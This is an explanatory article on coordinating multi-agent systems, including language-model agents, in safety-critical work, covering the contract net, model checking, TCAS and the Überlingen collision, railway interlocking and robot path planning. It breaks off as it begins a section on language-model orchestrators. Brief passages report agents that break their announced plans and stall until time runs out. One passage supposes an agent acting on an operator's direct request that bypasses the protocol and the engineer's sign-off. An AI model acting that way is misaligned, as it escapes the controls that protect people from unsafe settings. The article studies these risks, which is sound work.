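# Predictable and flexible coordination of multi-agent systems in safety-critical work

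## What coordination has to provide in safety-critical work

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs that share a task while each observes, decides and acts with some independence. Researchers have studied these systems since at least the 1980s, with air-traffic control among the early test problems. Many of the programs now contain a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and developers have begun to use them in work where a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment. Such work needs a coordination mechanism to settle which program does what, in what order and on whose authority. The mechanism can be a rigid set of message rules, a central controller, an unstructured conversation or a mixture of these, and the choice affects how predictable the system is.

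### Agents and their dependencies

*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives the usual definition of an agent, which has four properties. An agent runs without direct human intervention, exchanges messages with other agents or people, responds in time to changes around it, and takes the initiative towards a goal. These properties don't require much intelligence, and Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing an ordinary operating-system process that has them.

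In a classic agent, a programmer writes out the beliefs, goals and plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the language-model agent, whose behaviour comes from a pre-trained model. Developers add a role description, a memory, a planning step and tools such as web search or code execution. The resulting agent can read a maintenance report nobody formatted for it, but developers can no longer work out its next action from its source code, and the same input can lead to different actions.

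In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) name three assumptions in older theory about how programs coordinate that fail for LLM-based agents. An agent's output is now a sample from a probability distribution. Its messages are natural-language strings, so the receiver gets roughly the expected form most of the time. Meaning can also drift over several exchanges with no obvious error in any one of them. For example, "keep it at 11 bar" might start as a shut-off setting and become an operating target three messages later.

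*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. The survey pairs each kind of dependency with ways of handling it. Workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, book time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. If one activity needs another's output, somebody has to put them in sequence and announce when the output is ready. Activities that must happen at the same time need a schedule, and a large goal has to be divided into subtasks.

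Software agents pose a further difficulty because none of them sees the whole system. *Co-ordination in software agent systems* (Nwana, Lee and Jennings, 1996) points out that their local views and goals may therefore conflict, while some constraints, such as a budget or a response deadline, apply to the whole group. In its smallest example, two agents build a tower of three blocks, and one must wait for the other to put B on C before it places A on top. Agents that try to cooperate can still act incoherently if they have wrong beliefs about each other.

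### Two settings and a pressure vessel

Safety-critical industries require more than good average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically and has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. The severity of failures also matters separately from their frequency, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent can have an excellent average.

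One use of agents in safety-critical work is to support or control a plant, vehicle or medical procedure while it operates. *MICA* (2025), which describes an assistant for factory work, notes that coordination between language-model agents becomes less reliable when their observations are partial or arrive at different times. This is a problem on a shop floor, which has strict cycle times and safety limits. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) studies a group of agents that helps interpret heart ultrasound. It argues that a more accurate model does not remove the risk by itself, because uncertainty also spreads through the coordination between agents. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) covers control and cyber-physical systems, where software acts on physical equipment. Of the uses of language models in these systems,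 it ranks flexible multi-agent coordination as the most common and the least analysed, and reports that the stability of the whole group is rarely certified.

In the engineering setting, agents write requirements, analyse hazards, produce code and run tests instead of operating the system. Nothing in the plant moves while they work, and people have time to review the results. But an error that reviewers miss remains throughout later operation, and may go unnoticed until someone needs the shut-off.

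An invented case will serve for both. A pressure vessel has a limit of 12 bar. An automatic shut-off closes the feed valve when the measured pressure reaches 11.0 bar. It trips too often in normal operation, so the operators propose to raise the setting to 11.5. Four language-model agents handle the request. The requirements agent revises the specification, the hazards agent works out what could go wrong, the code agent changes the controller program, and the tests agent tries the new program in a simulator. One responsible engineer has to sign the change before it goes live. (An agent that adjusted the feed minute by minute would belong to the running-system setting.)

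Whether 11.5 bar is safe depends on how far the pressure climbs after the trip. Suppose the sensor can read 0.2 bar too low, and the pressure keeps rising by 0.2 bar per second until the valve has closed. If the valve takes one second to close, the worst peak is 11.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 11.9 bar. If it takes two seconds, the peak is 12.1 bar, which is above the limit. If the hazards agent uses one second, from the manufacturer's data sheet, and the tests agent uses two seconds, from last year's maintenance log, both calculate correctly but reach opposite conclusions. The agents also have simpler dependencies. The code agent needs a settled requirement before it can finish, the code and tests agents compete for one simulator, and all four agents write to the same specification.

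### Predictability and flexibility

Predictability here means how narrowly one can bound, in advance, the possible sequences of actions, their timing and their results. Each of these three can be checked separately.

If the four agents each act once, they can do so in 24 different orders. If requirements must come before hazards, and hazards before both code and tests, only two orders remain. If the agents can also send work back to each other without limit, the number of possible sequences is infinite.

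The maximum total time follows from the same rules plus a time limit on each step. For example, four steps of at most ten minutes each, with at most three passes through them, take no more than two hours. Without a cap on passes, the total time has no upper limit, however fast the agents usually are.

Variation in results should be measured. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions and scored how similar the runs were in outcome, actions and resource use. They call this consistency, and use "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The outcome score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36, and an even split would give 0. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1 because its outcomes don't vary, so the score should always be read alongside the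 success rate.

The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Outcome consistency was low throughout. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which is a problem where order matters to safety. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem. Some variation persisted even with sampling randomness set to zero, since rounding in parallel arithmetic and server load can change an output. The tasks were general research and customer service, done by single agents, so the scores do not transfer to a plant. I expect a group of such agents to vary more, though, unless the mechanism that coordinates them compensates for the differences.

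Flexibility is the range of situations a system can handle without redesign. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes it similarly, as the ability to adjust to changes in requirements, context of use and environment. Flexibility is the reason to use language models. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, compare them with classical agents, which offer precision, stability and verifiability but typically need redesign or retraining for a new task. A language-model agent can often take on the new task from a description or a few examples. If the valve manufacturer sends a letter about slow closing times halfway through the pressure-vessel change, a fixed sequence of forms has no place for it. A language-model agent can read the letter and identify that the hazard analysis needs to be revisited.

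Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* treats the trade-off between predictability and flexibility as a design choice, with predefined code paths for predictability on well-defined tasks and models that direct their own process when the steps are hard to foresee.

### Safety, liveness and deadlock

Engineers express a system's requirements as properties of its runs. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "no new setting reaches the controller before the engineer has signed". A single finite run can refute it, and engineers can find the moment of the breach in the log. A liveness property is a statement that something required eventually happens, such as "every change request ends in approval or rejection". No finite run can refute it, because the approval or rejection might still come. "Eventually" is therefore too weak for a shut-off,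 so engineers set a deadline instead. "The valve closes within two seconds of the trip" is a safety property, because it is refuted if the valve is still open when the two seconds are up.

Both kinds are necessary, because a group of agents that never does anything still satisfies the rule about signatures. A property of the workflow also does not guarantee a property of the plant, because the engineer may sign a setting that lets the vessel reach 12.1 bar.

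Deadlock, a state in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed, is the classic liveness failure. In the example, the tests agent waits for code, the code agent waits for a settled requirement, and the requirements agent waits for a test result that would show the valve's real closing time. Nwana and colleagues also describe livelock, in which agents keep acting, for example by passing a task back and forth, but make no progress.

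The dining philosophers problem is the textbook model of deadlock. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all pick up the left fork at once, they all wait for the right one and nobody eats. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language-model agents on this problem when they acted simultaneously and could not exchange messages. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 per cent, with three other models in between. Agents that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in 13.3 per cent. In a later study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 to 90 per cent of runs, while four closed models and Mistral-Small 24B stayed below 54 per cent. Agents in that study could collect a high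 reward in runs where nobody ate, so scoring a group on anything other than the required result can mislead.

The problem requires no reasoning harder than picking up two forks in a fixed order, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain these rates, though newer models may well do better.

### Proof, statistical bound and test record

People use the word "guarantee" for three kinds of evidence that differ a great deal in strength.

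A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions. In the dining philosophers problem, if the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of the two adjacent forks first, the five can never all be stuck waiting for one another. If they were, each would hold one fork and be waiting for a higher-numbered one held by the next philosopher. The fork numbers would then rise at every step around the table and still return to the first number, which is impossible. The proof requires no experiment and does not depend on how clever the philosophers are.

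When Hasan and BusiReddyGari put a related rule into the prompt (even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left), deadlock for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90 per cent to none in 20 runs. But a prompt doesn't guarantee compliance, and the proof applies only if agents follow the rule or ordinary code refuses the wrong fork. The proof also rules out only circular waiting. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60 per cent of runs even when agents took turns, largely because it kept choosing to wait until time ran out, which no rule about fork order would prevent.

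A statistical bound gives a maximum rate for an event at a stated level of confidence. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report zero deadlocks in 20 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the deadlock rate that reaches 16.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure support a bound of about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs, and showing a rate below one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. The runs must also be independent and resemble real use, and the count restarts with each new version of the model.

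If the tests agent reports that 40 simulator tests passed, the record covers only those 40 cases. It supports a bound that extends beyond those cases only if somebody drew them at random from the conditions of use. Test designers usually avoid random sampling, with good reason, because they want the awkward cases. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) observes that coordination errors such as deadlock are especially hard to find by testing. However, properties of the message structure can be proved even when the content of the messages is unpredictable.

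It might be possible to prove that no unsigned setting reaches the vessel's controller, but we could at best put a statistical bound on how often the hazards agent overlooks an out-of-date valve figure.

### Fixed protocols, central control and open conversation

Any coordination mechanism has to settle who may send messages to whom, who decides, when agents wait for each other and when the work ends. There are three basic ways to do it.

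A fixed protocol specifies, before the agents run, which messages they may send and in what order. In the contract net, for example, a manager announces a task, contractors bid, and the manager awards the work. Designers can examine every permitted sequence beforehand, but the protocol has no specific message for a situation they did not foresee.

Under central control, one component, the orchestrator, assigns the work and decides the next step. The orchestrator may be ordinary code or a language model, and the difference matters a good deal for predictability. Nwana and colleagues object that central control requires someone to have a view of the whole, which is unrealistic in many domains. Agents can also coordinate through a shared workspace, a common store that they read and write, with or without a controller.

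Open conversation is the free exchange of natural-language messages with no prescribed order or content, as in a group chat. It can prevent deadlock. In DPBench, three rounds of discussion before each move reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90 per cent to zero in 20 runs, while a single round reduced it only to 86.7 per cent. Even with three rounds, the agents did what they had announced only 76.2 per cent of the time.

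Real systems combine these approaches. Wang and colleagues expect classical and language-model agents to complement each other, with the classical agents still handling low-level control and providing the formal guarantees. In the pressure-vessel case, a fixed protocol could require the hazard analysis to come before the code, an orchestrator could allocate the simulator, and the hazards and tests agents could debate the valve's closing time freely within a message limit. Ordinary code would then block the new setting until the engineer had signed.

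## Fixed protocols

The contract net is the classic example of a fixed protocol. Smith designed it for networks of computers that share work without a central controller, and tested it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). A computer with a task to assign is that task's manager, and the computer that takes it on is the contractor. Any computer can play either role, or both at once for different tasks.

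### A contract on the pressure vessel

Suppose that an ordinary program, with no language model in it, handles the request to raise the shut-off setting from 11.0 to 11.5 bar. It needs to know how long the feed valve takes to close, so it acts as manager and offers this task to the four agents. In the later, standardised form of the protocol, the run goes like this:

1. The manager sends each agent a call for proposals. The call describes the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (here, access to valve records), the form a bid should take and a deadline of two minutes.
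2. Each agent replies with a bid or a refusal. The requirements and code agents refuse, because they have no access to the records. The hazards agent offers the manufacturer's figure within one minute. The tests agent offers a figure from last year's maintenance log within ten.
3. The manager accepts one bid and rejects the other.
4. The winner does the work and sends back a result, or reports that it has failed.

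With *n* agents there are *n* calls, at most *n* replies, at most *n* acceptances and rejections combined, and one result. That makes at most 3*n* + 1 messages, or 13 for four agents. Each refusal saves one message, because the manager does not need to reject an agent that has refused, so this run takes 11.

Smith's original protocol needs fewer messages. The manager broadcasts one announcement, unsuitable computers normally don't reply, and losing bidders receive no rejection. A task that attracts four bids therefore takes seven messages in all. Smith left out rejections because he expected them to increase traffic a great deal, but without them, delays to urgent tasks are harder to prevent. A bid is binding, and a computer may have several bids open at once, so it can win several contracts together. It queues them in order of arrival, and Smith acknowledges that an urgent task can get stuck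 behind a less important one. Limiting each computer to one open bid would prevent this, but a losing bidder would then sit idle until the deadline unless the manager told it that it had lost.

A lack of bids is also ambiguous because the agents may be busy, unqualified or occupied with tasks they rank higher. Smith therefore added a type of call that agents must answer immediately with one of these reasons. If all the agents are busy, the manager should wait and try again, but if they are all unqualified, it should relax its conditions because waiting will not produce a bid.

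### The protocol as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine lists the situations a program can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The manager's side of the contract fits in a short table.

| State | Event | Manager sends | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A task arrives | Call for proposals to every agent | Collecting |
| Collecting | A bid or refusal arrives | Nothing | Collecting |
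| Collecting | All have replied or the deadline passes, with at least one bid | One acceptance, and rejections to the other bidders | Waiting |
| Collecting | All have replied or the deadline passes, with no bids | Nothing | Failed |
| Waiting | The result arrives | Nothing | Done |
| Waiting | The contractor reports failure or the deadline passes | Nothing | Failed |

Without the deadlines, one agent that crashes before replying would keep the manager in Collecting forever. With two minutes for bids and thirty for the result, every run ends within 32 minutes. Smith also lets a manager announce a task again if nobody suitable has bid, which removes the upper limit unless the designer caps the number of announcements. With a cap of three, a run takes at most 36 minutes, because each repeat announcement adds at most two minutes.

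With deadlines, messages can arrive late. Smith considers a late bid harmless, since at worst the manager picks a poorer contractor. A late result can do more damage. If the manager gives up on the tests agent and hires the hazards agent instead, it may end up with two closing times, one from each. Every message in Smith's protocol names its contract, so the manager can recognise a result from a contract it has closed. The designer still has to decide what happens to that result. Discarding it keeps the machine simple, but here it would throw away the two-second figure, the one the engineer most needs to see.

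### Checking every reachable state

Such a machine is small enough to examine completely. Before the manager decides, each of the four agents has bid, refused or not yet replied, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Adding one starting state, four states in which the manager waits for the winner (one for each possible winner), and two end states gives 88 states in total.

A model checker is a program that explores these states. It begins at the start, generates every state that a single event can lead to, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It can then settle several questions for all possible runs:

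- **Deadlock.** The checker looks for a state, other than the two endings, that the system might never leave. If the designer removes the bid deadline and allows for crashes, the checker finds the state with three replies and one dead agent, and prints the events that led to it.
- **Bounded waiting.** The checker looks for loops. There are none here, because each event either adds a reply or moves the manager on. The longest run has seven events: the task's arrival, four replies, the decision and the result.
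- **Forbidden order.** The checker looks for a state in which the manager has taken a result from an agent whose bid it never accepted. The only route to Done passes through Waiting, so no such state exists.

The number of states grows fast as agents are added. If each agent can bid, refuse or fail to reply, four agents have 81 combinations of replies and twenty have about 3.5 billion. A realistic model must also include messages still in transit. Designers can often shrink the problem by treating similar agents as interchangeable and counting only how many do each. This reduces the 81 combinations to 15 and the 3.5 billion to 231.

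The proof covers only the model, which omits some details of the real system. For instance, the model may describe one contract when the real agents hold several. Suppose the hazards agent subcontracts part of its work to the tests agent, which subcontracts some of that part back to the hazards agent. If each can handle only one contract at a time, both wait forever, even though each contract passed the check separately. Smith's computers avoid this deadlock because they can suspend a contract that is waiting for a subcontract and take on other work in the meantime.

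The model also assumes that agents send only the permitted messages. A language-model agent might reply "probably, if the simulator is free", which is neither a bid nor a refusal. Ordinary code has to sort the replies, for example by treating anything unrecognisable as no reply at all, so that the deadline takes care of it. (Enforcing a protocol on language models in this way has a literature of its own, which a later section covers.)

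The model's most important omission is the content of the messages. The count stays at 88 only because the model represents nothing about a bid except that it was made. Checking the model therefore cannot show that a bid is honest or that the work is good. If the manager accepts the fastest bid, the hazards agent wins and reports a closing time of one second. The run has no deadlock, meets its deadlines and keeps to the permitted order, but the engineer sees a worst-case peak of 11.9 bar for a vessel that could reach 12.1. Fault-tolerant agreement, which keeps a group consistent even when some members send misleading messages, would not correct the figure either.

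### Standard languages for agents

A protocol for agents from different suppliers needs a shared vocabulary. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), developed in a US defence research programme in the early 1990s, separated the type of a message from its content. An agent could "ask" or "tell" another agent something in any notation the two had agreed on. Designers could build protocols such as the contract net from these message types. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later published a language that replaced KQML. It also published the version of the contract net with explicit refusals and rejections.

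Both languages were designed to give each message type an exact meaning, and FIPA defined those meanings by what agents believe and intend. For example, an agent may "inform" another of a fact only if it believes the fact and does not think the other already has a view on it. The message is meant to make the receiver believe the fact too.

In the late 1990s, critics including the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check whether it complies with a standard that defines messages by what the sender believes. A log may show that the hazards agent sent "the valve closes in one second", but not that the agent believed it. The critics proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Under this definition, an agent that bids to deliver a figure within ten minutes has promised to do so, and the log can show whether it kept that promise.

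The objection is even stronger for language models, because there is no agreed way to identify a model's beliefs. Agents built on these models also tend to communicate in ordinary language, and Bădică and colleagues point out that this brings back the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to reduce.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Airliners rely on a fixed protocol when they are less than a minute from a collision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, or ACAS in international rules) is a computer on board each aircraft that works independently of air traffic control. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the current generation. The computer queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, height and closing speed. It then divides distance by closing speed to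 estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest.

TCAS II first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look out for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. At cruising height, the thresholds for the two advisories are 48 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to the German accident investigators' report on the Überlingen collision (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

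The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend, so their computers coordinate by radio. Before choosing a direction, each aircraft checks whether it has received a message from the other. If it has, it takes the direction opposite to the other's. If it hasn't, it compares the likely results of climbing and descending, and prefers a direction that doesn't take it through the other aircraft's height. It then transmits its choice once a second as a restriction on the other aircraft, so an aircraft that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending.

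Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses a direction, and the other chooses the opposite one. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. Addresses are unique, so exactly one aircraft reverses, without further negotiation. The addresses break the symmetry between the two aircraft, as the numbered forks do for the dining philosophers.

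Complementary advice keeps aircraft apart only under certain conditions. The calculation assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. The other aircraft must report its height correctly and must not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advice. The system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few new ones. This estimate comes from simulations and statistics, which are much weaker evidence than the argument about unique addresses.

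In TCAS II the choice of advisory follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and tuned over millions of simulated encounters. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer has calculated in advance. The designers provide a model of how encounters develop, with probabilities for the movements of both aircraft and the responses of their pilots. They also assign a cost to each undesirable event. The computer then works backwards from the closest approach and finds the lowest expected cost *V* for each state *s*:

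*V*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

Here *c* is the immediate cost of an action, and *P* is the probability that it leads to the next state *s′*.

In an example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory 10, because needless advisories disturb traffic and make pilots trust the system less. At the last possible moment for an advisory, the risk of collision is 0.5 per cent without one and 0.01 per cent with one. The expected penalty is therefore 50 points without an advisory and 10 + 1 = 11 with one, so the table entry is "advise". One second earlier, the other aircraft has an even chance of turning away, which would end the danger. The expected penalty for waiting is then half of 11, or 5.5, while the penalty for an immediate advisory is at least 10, so the entry is "wait".

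In flight, the ACAS X computer estimates the current state and looks up the action with the lowest expected penalty in a precomputed table. Engineers can examine the whole table beforehand, and the same estimate always gives the same advice. But the advice is only as good as the model and penalties used to compute the table. ACAS X still exchanges complementary restrictions so that it can coordinate with aircraft that still carry TCAS II.

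### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* identifies them as a Bashkirian Airlines passenger flight from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both had working TCAS II computers, and Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both.

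One controller was on duty there while his colleague rested. The BFU found that management had tolerated this practice for years. The controller on duty was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen took up most of his attention, partly because a telephone fault stopped him from handing it over. The visual conflict warning on his radar was also off because of maintenance work. Controllers in Karlsruhe received such a warning two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

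At 21:34:42 universal time, both TCAS computers issued a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. His message lasted almost eight seconds. As it ended, at 21:34:56, the Tupolev's computer announced "climb, climb" and the Boeing's "descend, descend", but the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down. The computers had given the Boeing the descent because it had been 25 to 50 feet lower.

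The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, ahead and to the right. It was to the left and had begun to descend, which his radar did not yet show.

The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory and, at 21:35:10, a stronger one to increase the descent. They reported this to Zurich at 21:35:19, once the frequency was free, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not hear them. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's computer announced "increase climb". The two aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

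The coordination protocol had worked throughout. The investigators found no sign of a malfunction, and the two computers gave opposite advice from the first resolution advisory until the impact. The controller's plan would have worked too. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so if either had stayed level, they would have passed with slightly more than the required 1,000 feet between them. They collided because the crews followed different plans, and both crews descended as a result.

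TCAS II could in principle have reversed its advice during the encounter and told the Boeing to climb. According to the BFU, a reversal required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in the direction of the new advice, at least nine seconds to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four seconds to remain. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. At Überlingen, one crew obeyed its advisory and the other did the opposite, so both aircraft descended. Their rates of descent were almost the same and they stayed less than 100 feet apart, so the conditions for a reversal were never met.

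### Which instruction takes precedence

The documents in force gave pilots different instructions for what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. A technical annex of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. ICAO's operating procedures left the decision to the pilot's best judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also said that pilots must follow its advisories. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The Boeing's operator had a clearer rule that pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory.

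Europe's joint aviation authorities had told pilots to follow TCAS in exactly this situation, but their guidance did not bind either airline. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedure differently. The BFU listed the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the late instruction from Zurich, the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending and the staffing of the control centre.

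The controller could not see the advisories. Under ICAO's rules, controllers had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an advisory, but pilots had to make that report by voice over a busy frequency. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after it was issued, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. The controller could therefore change the outcome of the protocol between the two computers without sending or receiving any of its messages.

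In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction, whether the instruction came before, during or after the advisory. ICAO's procedures now explicitly require this. The BFU also called for uniform rules, better pilot training and an automatic link to show advisories to controllers, and it asked the Swiss authorities to ensure that at least two controllers were on active duty in Zurich at all times. In the EU, a December 2011 regulation, listed in the reference article *TCAS II version 7.1*, set common operating procedures for collision avoidance.

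The software also changed, with new reversal logic in version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008. The FAA traces this logic to Überlingen and to a near-collision in Japan in 2001. In both cases, a crew manoeuvred against its advisory. The new logic detects when two aircraft are climbing or descending together with little vertical separation, and can reverse the advisory for the crew that is complying, so it no longer relies entirely on both crews to comply.

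Version 7.1 also replaced the ambiguous message "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old message always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but some pilots had increased it.

The designer of the pressure-vessel protocol also has to settle which instructions take precedence. Suppose an operator tired of false trips messages the code agent directly and asks for 11.5 bar tonight, while the manager is still waiting for the valve's closing time. The state table has no entry for that request, and a language-model agent trained to be helpful may well act on it. The designer has to decide beforehand that the protocol outranks direct requests, give every agent the same rule, and make sure the operators know it.

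## Central control and shared workspaces

Agents that obey a single orchestrator cannot follow different plans the way the crews at Überlingen did, but the group is only as predictable as the orchestrator.

### Railway interlocking

A train goes where the points (the movable rails at a junction) direct it, so it cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it may need more than a kilometre to stop. Railways therefore divide the track into routes, each running from one signal to the next. The signaller requests routes through a device called an interlocking, which controls the signals and points. *Why does it fail?* (2026) defines two routes as conflicting if different trains cannot safely use them at the same time. The interlocking never locks two conflicting routes at once.

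For example, platforms 1 and 2 at a station might share one set of points onto a single line. When the signaller requests the route from platform 1, the interlocking checks that no locked route overlaps it and that no train is standing on the points. It then moves the points, waits for confirmation that they have locked, and only then clears the signal. If the signaller now requests the route from platform 2, platform 2's signal stays red until the first train is clear of the points.

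The interlocking contains no timetable and does not choose which train goes first. The signaller makes that choice, and a bad choice causes delays but no collision. This division keeps the safety-critical part simple enough to prove safe. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how this is done for the computer interlockings on British main lines. Each interlocking repeatedly reads its inputs, computes its responses and sends its commands. The rules for the responses are different at every site, so every site needs its own proof.

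A typical interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so a model checker cannot visit them one by one as it could with the 88 states of the contract net. Iliasov and colleagues use induction instead. They write each safety rule as an invariant, a statement that must always be true, such as "whenever a command moves a set of points, the track over them is clear". Their tool, SafeCap, checks that the invariant holds at start-up and that no single update can break it. If both are true, the invariant holds after any number of updates. With about 50 invariants and 10,000 possible updates, SafeCap makes about 500,000 small checks, and this number grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

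By 2021 the team had verified 26 British interlockings, 20 of them in live projects. In the trials the tool found known errors in minutes, whereas manual checks take weeks. It also raised alarms about situations that other rules made impossible. These alarms were still useful, because a later change to a seemingly unrelated part of the data could make those situations possible.

The tool proves that the program obeys the signalling rules, which is weaker than proving that trains never collide. Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, and operators deliberately let two trains share a platform. The hardware and wiring need separate safety arguments. Liveness properties, such as that every train entering a route eventually leaves it, are harder still to prove. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) reports a model check of 137 properties on an interlocking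 of realistic size, but leaves that one for later.

### Planning for many robots

A centre that also plans the movements has a much larger problem to solve. Ten robots can be arranged in a warehouse with 1,000 cells in 1,000 × 999 × … × 991 ways, or about 10³⁰. If each robot can wait or move in one of four directions, the ten have almost ten million possible joint moves at every step.

Clever search avoids most of these combinations, but probably not in every case. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (2015) considers four goals: minimising the total arrival time, the last robot's arrival time, the total distance and the longest distance any robot travels. Finding the best plan for any of these goals is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method whose running time stays polynomial on all inputs. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, showed that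 the problems remain NP-hard on flat maps without bridges. Yu recommends changing the building, for example by adding one-way lanes, so that robots travelling in opposite directions rarely share a path.

*Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner that finds paths for one robot at a time and deals with collisions only as they turn up. It first finds each robot's shortest path as if that robot were alone, then checks the paths for collisions. Suppose robots 1 and 2 both reach cell D at step 2. Only one of them can be there, so the planner opens two branches, one barring robot 1 from D at step 2 and the other barring robot 2. In each branch it finds a new path only for the barred robot. It always continues with the branch that has the lowest total travel time, and stops when that branch has no collisions. In the paper's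 example, each robot alone needs three steps, or six in total. Either branch makes one robot wait for a step, so the best plan takes seven steps in total.

The proof that this plan is the best possible has two parts. First, a branch's total path length never exceeds that of any valid plan within it, because each robot takes the shortest path the restrictions allow. Second, splitting a branch never loses a valid plan, because every valid plan obeys at least one of the two new restrictions. So when the open branch with the shortest total path length has no conflicts, no valid plan can be shorter.

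The method also finds a plan whenever one exists. If none exists, for example because two robots must swap ends in a corridor with no passing place, it adds restrictions forever, so the designer needs to test separately beforehand whether the problem is solvable. The running time depends heavily on the map. With one bottleneck and *m* alternative ways to reach it, conflict-based search examines 2*m* + 14 positions and the standard joint search examines *m*² + 3. For *m* = 100, that is 214 against 10,003. In a small open area where the robots' shortest paths cross in many places, conflict-based search examines 54 positions and the joint search examines 8. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

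Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026) report in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* that planners now find optimal plans for the low hundreds of robots and good ones for thousands. They also point out that a conflict-free plan on a grid can still let real robots collide. If one robot enters a cell while another leaves it at a right angle, their centres are only 0.71 of a cell apart halfway through the step, so round robots with a larger diameter than that would touch.

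### A language model as orchestrator

Interlockings and path planners need a problem that somebody has already put into formal terms. A request to raise a shut-off setting arrives as prose, with attachments, and this is where developers turn to a language model as orchestrator. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a pattern called Magentic, in which the developer supplies a goal, a manager model and some specialist agents. For the pressure vessel, a run might go like this:

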